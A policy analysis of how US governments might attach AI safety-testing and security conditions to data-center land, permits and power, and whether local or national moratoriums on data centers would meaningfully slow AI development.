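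The argument about jurisdiction is only partly convincing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies, so Congress could impose duties on them wherever their servers are. Having the servers in the US mainly helps with inspections and with protection against theft or seizure. Location alone also isn't enough, because a government has to write rules before it can enforce them. In July 2025, when most of the world's AI computing was already in the US, the government dropped the main safety duties it had planned to attach to federal sites.

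### What Biden asked of companies on federal land

President Biden had set out those duties in *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order he signed on January 14. He told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites where private companies could build frontier AI data centers. The order defined these as data centers able to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best available. Companies would compete for the sites, and their applications had to describe the training they planned and how they would secure it.

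The leases were to include several conditions related to safety:

- The company would follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including the protection of model weights.
- It would sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute on research and evaluations, covering any model developed, run or stored at the site.
- It would report who had invested in the site and in the AI models there, and exclude investors whom the government considered a security risk.
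- It would work with the government on regular assessments of what its models meant for national security.

The company also had to pay all the project's costs, including environmental reviews and new transmission lines, and obtain enough new clean power to match its use hour by hour. The Defense Department had to write rules for protecting the computing hardware, with penalties, and review them every year.

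The testing duty had two large gaps. First, the lease terms did not specify what a company had to do if an evaluation found that a model was dangerous. The government could have examined the model, but would have had no right under the lease to delay its release. Second, the duty applied only to companies that had a contract with the government and owned or operated a data center. A developer that rented space from one of these companies would not have had to sign anything, although its models were within the scope of the evaluations.

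IFP criticized the order for different reasons. It thought the security standards were too weak, and that the clean-power rule was impractical because gas would have to supply much of the power in the near term. It also thought the order did too little to speed up permits, which would have left companies with new duties and an uncertain reward.

### What Trump kept and dropped

President Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, about three weeks after the departments' deadline for choosing winners. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), kept the offer of federal land and faster permits but dropped most of what the government had asked for in return.

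| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal land | Defense and Energy sites, with Interior land for clean power | Defense, Energy and Interior land |
| Environmental reviews | Faster | Faster, with more exemptions |
| Power supply | New clean power, matched hourly | No clean-power duty |
| Public money | Company pays all costs | Loans, grants and tax incentives possible |
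| Security | Federal standards, including for model weights | Security considerations on military bases only |
| Model testing | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | None |
| Investors | Reporting and exclusions | None |

Trump's order covers AI data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand. A project can qualify for support because of its size alone or because its sponsor commits at least $500 million. The developer doesn't have to let anyone test its models or tell the government what it trains.

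The government can still get stronger security as a customer. According to Mondaq's *Energy, Data Centers, and the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, the administration's 2025 plan supports high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. But these data centers would protect only the models those agencies use, and a developer could train its next model somewhere less secure.

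### The Energy Department's own sites

The day after Trump's order, the Energy Department announced that it had chosen four sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). The department had not yet asked companies for proposals, so Biden's lease terms never took effect there.

The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* lists three criteria for judging offers for the Paducah site in Kentucky: technological readiness, financial viability, and plans for getting permits. In July 2026 the department announced a partnership to redevelop part of the site with more than $100 billion of private money (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026). The investment firm Brookfield will develop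 and operate the data center, which will have its own gas and battery plant (ChinaTechNews, *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus*, 2026).

At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the department's nuclear security agency has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center with about 2 GW of on-site power. NNSA (2026) notes that the project still needs "safety and security evaluations", but doesn't mention tests of AI models. The Oak Ridge site in Tennessee has made less progress. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by August the department had stopped accepting proposals for it and was concentrating on Kentucky and Ohio.

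Neither Brookfield nor Amentum develops frontier models, so to add testing duties to these leases, the government would have to make the leaseholder pass them on to the AI company that eventually used the chips.

Federal sites also cover only a small part of the industry. The proposed data center at Savannah River would equal about 3 percent of current US AI capacity, and the largest sites operating today are on private land. To bind most frontier developers, a government would need to attach terms to something they all use, such as the grid.

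### The conditions that already come with power

American governments do attach conditions to electricity, but these concern who pays, where the power comes from and when a data center has to use less of it.

Arshad reports that some states now require data centers to bring their own power. Delaware acted in August 2026. The federal government's approach is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which technology companies promised to pay for the power their data centers need. The pledge supports the plan for Savannah River, where on-site generation is meant to keep the data center's costs off other customers' bills.

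The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity markets, is also changing its rules for connecting large users. Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* describes new FERC rules in early 2026 that aim to fit data centers into the grid more smoothly. It also reports a move toward requiring data centers to disclose their energy use, which would make large sites easier to monitor.

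The closest existing model for a safety bargain may be the flexible grid connection. In CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, Arushi Sharma Frank proposes a "flexibility compact" that would make a data center's promise to cut demand contractually enforceable. The grid operator would check compliance using live data from the site. Frank advises Emerald AI and data center developers, which would gain from such rules.

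This shows that a power contract can impose a duty that lasts for years after the connection opens. But a duty to test models would be harder to check than a duty to reduce demand, which a grid operator can measure in seconds. Determining whether a model would help someone build a weapon would require specialists with access to the model, and a good deal of judgment.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that governments create fast lanes for data centers that meet certain criteria. Their examples include using clean energy, paying for grid upgrades, cutting demand when supplies are tight and bringing economic benefits. Britain and Australia already offer faster approval or regulatory priority based on similar criteria. A safety condition could fit into such a system, but the criteria they list are about energy and the economy.

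### Who has the authority to ask

An electricity regulator may lack the authority to require AI safety testing. State commissions regulate what utilities charge their customers, and FERC focuses mainly on fair rates and reliable supply. Utilities generally can't favor one customer over a similar one without a reason related to the service. A commission that moved a developer up the queue for power because its models had passed a safety test would risk a lawsuit.

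Environmental permits have the same problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* links these permits to laws such as the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. An agency could refuse an air permit because a plant would pollute too much, but it would struggle to justify refusing one over the data center's weak cybersecurity.

A government has much more freedom when it acts as a landlord or lender, because it can set terms that a company may accept or reject. IFP points to the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories. Companies that take the money must promise not to expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China. The Commerce Department can demand regular reports on security and take the money back if a company breaks the conditions. Biden's order similarly relied on the government's position as a landlord.

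Congress could also require testing by every frontier developer, and some lawmakers want to block new data centers until safety laws are in place. A testing law would be better if it could pass, because it would cover companies that need no help with power and the government wouldn't have to give anything in exchange. The bargain's advantage is that a president could start it with existing powers, but the next president could end it just as easily, as happened to Biden's order after six months.

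### When developers can get power elsewhere

The government's offer is worth only as much as the time it saves compared with the developer's next best option. Suppose an ordinary grid connection takes three years, on-site gas takes two and a federal fast track takes one. At Carnegie's rate, the fast track is worth about $11 billion to a 1 GW project that would otherwise wait for the grid. If the developer can get turbines, the fast track is worth about $5.5 billion plus any savings from cheaper power. If the turbines could arrive within a year, it would be worth only the savings on power.

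Companies are becoming less dependent on the grid even at gigawatt scale, which may reduce the government's leverage over the largest campuses. xAI has arranged to rent more than a gigawatt of turbines, and the plan for Savannah River includes about 2 GW of on-site power. Phillips-Robins and his colleagues say on-site gas works best at sites of a few hundred megawatts, as a bridge until a grid connection is ready, which suggests the government would keep some of that leverage.

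The government could respond by offering help with turbines as well. The Defense Production Act allows the president to make manufacturers fill orders for national defense before others. IFP proposes using it for turbines and transformers, and adding security conditions to loans under another part of the same law. A government could also attach conditions to turbine priority, which would be valuable given the backlogs. Other buyers, including utilities that need turbines for homes and factories, would have to wait longer, so using the law for AI companies would probably be unpopular.

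This bargain is also in tension with good energy policy, because a fast lane is valuable only while the ordinary queue is slow. If regulators removed speculative requests and approved all projects faster, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues also recommend, developers would have less reason to accept safety obligations. A government shouldn't keep the queue slow just to preserve its leverage, because factories and households need new connections too.

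### Competition between states

Developers can also avoid a single state's safety obligations by building in another state. OpenAI's project in Abilene, Texas, received its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying. If New York demanded safety tests and Texas didn't, a developer that could get power equally fast in both would choose Texas.

A state that can provide power sooner than its neighbors has some room to set conditions. If a neighbor would take a year longer, the delay would cost a 100 MW project $550 million, while typical tax breaks from that neighbor would be worth $338 million. The faster state could therefore impose conditions costing the project roughly $210 million before losing it. If the neighbor were only six months slower, its tax breaks would outweigh the cost of the delay.

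Federal conditions would avoid this competition within the country if they applied everywhere. They would also make sites abroad somewhat more attractive, but a developer would have to weigh a few security and testing duties against the risks of moving its most valuable work overseas.

### What a workable condition would contain

The duty should apply to the model developer as well as the data center's owner. The owner's lease could require every tenant using more than 100 MW, the threshold in Trump's order, to sign the same terms. Those terms should also cover every frontier model the developer trains, at any site. Otherwise the developer could use the federally supported site to serve customers and train its most dangerous model at a private site with no conditions.

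Government specialists would test the site's defenses by trying to break in, as IFP suggests, and would evaluate each new frontier model before the company released it or used it widely internally. The agreement would have to specify which results would delay a model and who would decide, which Biden's lease terms didn't do. A data center can operate for decades while models change every few months, so the agreement should refer to standards that the government updates, with annual reviews like those Biden planned for hardware security.

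The developer would also report its large training runs. Inspectors could check those reports against the site's electricity use to find impossible claims, such as a run that would have needed more power than the site drew. They would need records from the computers themselves to find a training run disguised as work for customers.

Deciding what happens after a breach is the hardest part. Cutting off a site's power would be a severe penalty. Carnegie estimates that a 100 MW data center with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month, so shutting down a 1 GW site would cost about $2 billion a month. But companies might not believe the threat, because a shutdown would also interrupt service for customers who had done nothing wrong, and a government that wanted to stay ahead of China would hesitate to order one.

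Smaller penalties are more credible, but they have to be large by ordinary standards. Forfeiting a $500 million deposit after a serious breach would cost a company about a week's revenue from a 1 GW site. Holding back the next stage of construction would hurt more. The Savannah River lease would be phased, and a government could release each phase only after the tenant met its duties in the previous one. At Carnegie's rate, a year's delay to the next gigawatt would cost about $5.5 billion, without affecting customers already using the site.

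That penalty works only while the company still wants to expand. Once the last phase is running, the government would need to rely on fines, the deposit, and its right not to renew the lease. A contract for a finished site should therefore require a larger deposit than one for a site that is still growing.

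## The case for and against blocking data centers to slow AI

A government can also refuse data centers the power, permits or land they need, no matter what safety requirements their developers would accept. Many American towns did this in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to the dangers of AI. Some politicians and AI safety advocates hope similar restrictions could slow AI development.

### Why people oppose data centers

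On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them, according to Giella's *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (2026). Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Five Ohio communities banned data centers outright, and at least five others banned those using more than 25 MW. The one exception among the 41 was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

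Surveys show similar opposition. Arshad cites a summer survey in which 61 percent of US adults, and 70 percent of those under 30, opposed new data centers in their area. In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building data centers.

Most opponents object to a data center's local effects. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity, noise and land. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organizers have fought over for years. The complaint about costs has some basis. Arshad cites Cornell University researchers who studied four grids and found that data centers paid $3.12 billion of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth in 2025.

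Many neighbors would accept a quiet data center that used little water and paid for its own power. People who want to slow AI would still object, because it would add as much computing as any other site of its size.

### Moratoriums and the lawsuits against them

More than 100 American communities had data center moratoriums by March 2026, according to Senator Bernie Sanders' office (2026, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). By August, more than 25 towns in New Jersey alone had banned data centers (Hayes, 2026, *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*).

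On July 14, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. It covers projects that need more than 50 MW and lasts up to a year, while the state writes rules to protect its grid and environment (ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year*, 2026). *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that large projects totaling more than 12 GW, not all of them data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state. Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

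Texas has far more at stake. Governor Abbott's August pause on new grid connections threatened to delay about 300 large projects but did not cover many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). In September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centers (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). But the regulator was reviewing permits again by November 18 (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

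Developers are fighting the local bans in court. In August, DC Blox sued Nashville, arguing that the city's moratorium violated its rights to due process and equal protection. Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) describes similar cases against Wixom, Michigan, and Urbana, Ohio. Another developer is suing Gibraltar, Michigan, over a one-year moratorium, according to CBS News. No clear pattern of rulings has emerged. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one developer's challenge without prejudice, so the developer can refile (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

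A developer's lawsuit can end a local moratorium even if the case never reaches a verdict. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News that suing costs a developer fairly little but imposes a real cost on a local government. In Hill County, Texas, the company behind an $80 million project sued within weeks of the county's moratorium, and the county dropped it.

Projects with permits are especially hard to stop. Trenton, Ohio, banned data centers above 25 MW with about 80 percent of the vote, but the real estate company Prologis already had approval for a 250 MW one. Prologis argues that its permits and the $42 million it has spent give it a right to finish. In Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, planners approved a data center under the old zoning rules because the developers had applied before the city changed them. New bans are therefore more likely to stop data centers due to open in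 2028 or later than those due in 2027.

The energy analytics firm Orennia estimates that the midterm elections put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is about three times what the US still has to add to reach 100 GW of AI capacity by 2030. But projects at risk may still go ahead, and developers would have left much of this capacity unbuilt anyway.

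### The proposed national moratorium

The most ambitious proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March. The U.S. Senate bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, including projects already under way. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 MW with the dense or liquid-cooled servers typical of AI.

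The halt would end only after Congress passed laws that expressly lifted it. Those laws would also have to require the federal government to approve AI products as safe before release, ensure that workers share in the economic gains, prevent new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills or harming the environment, and let affected communities reject new data centers.

The ban on upgrades could make this much stricter than an ordinary power shortage, in which a company can still replace old chips with better ones. The bill counts server racks as part of a data center, so it might also prevent companies from replacing chips, although it doesn't define "upgrading". But companies could keep training models on the chips they already had. They could also use new models internally without approval, because the required review applies only before release.

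The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. In March, the Associated Press thought it unlikely to advance in either chamber (PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). Democrats have since won both chambers, which helps, but the House version had only nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June. President Trump, who ordered faster permits for data centers, could also veto it.

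### The argument for blocking

Sanders's office says a moratorium would slow AI to "give democracy a chance to catch up". Ocasio-Cortez wants no further expansion until the country has rules to address what she calls the "existential harm" of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to link data centers, the most visible sign of AI in many communities, with the technology itself.

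Blocking data centers has practical advantages over most other ways of slowing AI. Towns and states already have the zoning and permit powers they need, and voters have shown they will support using them. Officials can tell whether someone is building a 250 MW data center without knowing anything about the models it will run. Enforcing a law that limited dangerous training runs, by contrast, would require inspectors with access to the computers.

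A national moratorium would also give AI companies a reason to help pass AI safety laws. They can normally keep expanding while Congress argues, but under the bill they couldn't build new data centers until Congress acted. The moratorium is a much harsher version of granting permits in exchange for safety obligations.

The bill cites well-known AI researchers in support. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He and Yoshua Bengio have called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. The bill also quotes two company leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as open to slowing down.

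However, none of these statements endorses a ban on building data centers. Hassabis said he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei set a similar condition about other countries. In 2025, Amodei's company had asked the government to speed up data center permits.

### How much delay a block could cause

A rough calculation shows how much the delay depends on the size of the block. It assumes that the world has 50 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2026, 35 GW of it in the US, and that capacity would double every year without a block. It also assumes that chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3. As in the earlier power-freeze example, the delay also depends on whether algorithms keep improving at that rate or slow in proportion to compute.

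| Block | World AI power missing when it ends | Delay if algorithms improve as before | Delay if algorithms slow with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York for one year, stopping 1 GW | 1% | 2 days | 4 days |
| A quarter of new US capacity for two years | 13% | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| All new US capacity for two years, while other countries keep building | 53% | 4 months | 9 months |
| The national bill for two years, with no upgrades and no growth abroad | 75% | 12 months | 24 months |

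The second row is about the most that state and local bans could plausibly achieve by the end of 2028. It probably overstates the delay, because it is based on the assumption that no blocked project finds another site. The leading developers would also lose less than the average company, since they can outbid others for the remaining capacity.

The last row is an upper limit because it assumes that the bill's export controls stop growth outside the US, although China makes some of its own chips. The delay would also be shorter if AI were already speeding up research. If algorithms were improving ninefold a year, the bill would delay progress by about eight months rather than twelve.

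### Would projects simply move?

Many blocked projects would move, though the table's second row assumes they don't. A developer that can't build in Trenton can try another county, or a state that wants the tax revenue. It could also avoid a fight over grid connections by generating its own power from gas. Some projects might go abroad, where the US would have less control over them.

Supporters can answer that moving delays developers and costs them money, and that governments can block some of the alternatives. Gas turbines need air permits, so a state can block on-site power too. Texas did this in September, when Abbott's permit freeze halted even off-grid projects, according to RGV Business Journal's *Abbott freezes all state permits for data centers* (2026).

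The national bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, to keep companies from moving their data centers abroad. That could work for a while, since American companies design most of the world's AI chips. But it would anger allies and take foreign customers away from American chipmakers, and other countries would have a strong incentive to smuggle chips or develop their own. Local bans don't prevent relocation, so they would mainly change where companies build.

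### Chips waiting in storage

Critics of a pause also worry that AI might improve in a sudden jump when the pause ends. If factories kept making chips, companies could store them and switch them all on together, and people would have less time to notice and fix problems than if AI had improved steadily. After the two-year national halt in the table, the world would have about an eighth of the compute it would otherwise have had, so catching up completely would mean a roughly eightfold increase.

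But companies probably couldn't catch up that fast. Chips need buildings, cooling and power, and a construction ban would stop companies from preparing these. To return to the old trend within a year of the halt, they would have to add 350 GW, seven times the world's present AI capacity. Storing chips would also be expensive, because after two years newer chips would do about twice as much work per watt. Most buyers would therefore cancel orders unless they expected the ban to end soon.

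The risk of a jump is greater when a government blocks only the last step, connection to the grid. During a pause on connections, such as the one in Texas, developers could finish their buildings and fill them with servers, and many sites could start at about the same time when it ends. A government worried about a jump should stop construction early or limit how much capacity can connect each month after a pause.

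New algorithms could cause a jump even without stored chips. Researchers would keep finding them during the halt, and some would show their full value only in the larger training runs possible afterwards. Supporters can reply that even a complete catch-up would only bring AI to where it would have been without the halt, with two more years of safety research done. That is a good answer if researchers used those years well, but going through several years' worth of progress in a few months would still be dangerous.

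### A shift toward software

Developers that can't add chips would put more effort into algorithms, which satellites can't detect. This is why Barnett thinks a long delay would also require limits on algorithm research. Blocking gigawatt sites also wouldn't prevent someone from discovering an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, which AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and others think is possible.

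Supporters can point out that companies already have strong reasons to look for better algorithms. With fewer chips, they could run fewer experiments, so they might make less progress despite trying harder. A fixed group of data centers would also be easier to monitor than one that doubles every year. Under the bill, the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site's energy use and could carry out inspections, although neither would show what researchers had discovered.

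Which side is right depends partly on timing. While humans still do most of the research, a shortage of experiments probably slows software progress. Once AI does most of the research, a software intelligence explosion might need no new data centers, in which case a construction ban would come too late to stop it.

### Which developers would fall behind

Under a block, a developer with plenty of finished data centers would keep its compute, while one that was counting on new sites would fall behind its plans. If the developer that fell behind were the more careful one, the block would make AI development less safe. OpenAI and Anthropic would also depend more heavily on the companies that rent them data centers.

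The same freeze would help a careful developer that was already ahead. It would also relieve the pressure to match every rival's spending on new sites. Nobody can know in advance which effect would be larger, and people disagree about which developers are careful.

The US as a whole could also lose ground to China. China probably couldn't take the lead within two years using its own chips, since Huawei makes so few. The danger would be greater if Chinese companies could buy or rent the American chips that could no longer be installed in the US. The bill's export ban addresses this risk, but state and local moratoriums can't.

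### What happens if the bills come down

Safety advocates who rely on local anger may lose their allies once companies address the complaints. In the Cornell study, data centers shifted about $5.1 billion in costs to others in one year across four grids. That is about a tenth of what a single gigawatt of AI capacity can cost, so the industry could afford to pay it. Many companies have already promised to cover the cost of their power.

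Texas shows how quickly a politician's position can change. In November 2025, Abbott wanted the state to become an "epicenter of AI development". The following summer, before an election, he froze data center approvals and wrote that they must "pay their own way". Regulators were reviewing permits again about two weeks after the election. The freeze was not meant to make AI safer, so progress on AI safety played no part in ending it.

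Even the national campaign seems unsure which argument to emphasize. In March, Sanders's office listed "the future of humanity" among the things AI products must not threaten. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) lists "long-term economic and social stability" instead.

Still, the alliance may last longer than critics expect. Paying for grid upgrades doesn't address objections to a data center's noise or size. Trenton's ban is in the city charter, so it would outlast public anger unless the city amended the charter again or a court struck the ban down. Some people who first objected to their electricity bills may also come to worry about AI. But a campaign that wants to keep their support should be open about its aim of slowing AI, because neighbors who think the dispute is about noise will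 stop fighting once they get what they asked for.

### Would a delay make AI safer?

Extra time helps only if people use it to reduce the danger from AI. New York is using its moratorium to write rules about energy and the environment, and Texas used its pause to audit power, water and tax breaks. Neither requires anyone to test an AI model. The national bill, by contrast, would require Congress to pass an AI safety law before construction could resume.

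Safety researchers disagree about whether scarce compute would help their work. One reader of *AI 2040: Plan A* argued that it would, because some research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) needs almost no compute. He named the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, John Wentworth and Byrnes. He expected scarcity to slow the leading AI companies but not these researchers, which would give the researchers more time to find a solution.

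Other safety research requires chips and access to the strongest models, for example to test whether a new model deceives its users or to study how it works internally. A company short of compute might cut these experiments before it cut work for paying customers. To protect such research, a moratorium would have to set computing aside for it, and none of the current ones do.

A delay may also be more valuable at some times than at others. If AI becomes dangerous around 2030, a six-month delay then would let researchers study the systems that worry them, while the same delay in 2027 would give them only weaker systems to study. Voters who had lived through one long pause might also not accept another. The argument for acting early is that nobody knows when the critical moment will come, and a construction ban has little effect for a year or more.

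Local bans might delay AI by three to seven weeks, which is too short to matter much for research or legislation. A delay of a year or two could matter a great deal, but only a national moratorium or an international agreement could achieve it.

### An international limit instead

An agreement between the US and China would avoid several of these problems because neither country would have to stop alone, and it would meet the condition that Hassabis and Amodei set. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two governments delay superintelligence by ten years, far longer than any block in the table. But such an agreement would require each country to let the other inspect its data centers, and it would take years to negotiate, while a town can pass a zoning rule in a few weeks.

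Plan A also differs from a moratorium by restricting algorithms rather than construction. One reader pointed out that this would make an algorithmic breakthrough more dangerous, because far more hardware would be available to run the new algorithms. A construction ban has the opposite weakness, because it holds the supply of hardware fixed while algorithms keep improving.

Plan A doesn't insist that its approach is best. The scenario also includes a longer halt, Plan S, which one of its writers called a serious proposal that might even be better.

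A national moratorium might make an agreement more likely. The bill's export ban would give other countries a reason to pass similar laws, and China might take American proposals more seriously if the US had already stopped building. Critics would answer that stopping first gives up the best US bargaining chip before China has offered anything.

The choice also affects what would happen if an agreement failed. One reader understood Plan A to predict that the treaty would eventually collapse. If it did, both countries would return to an arms race with all the data centers they had built in the meantime. A long limit on construction would leave them with much less computing power, although anyone who had kept improving algorithms would need less of it.
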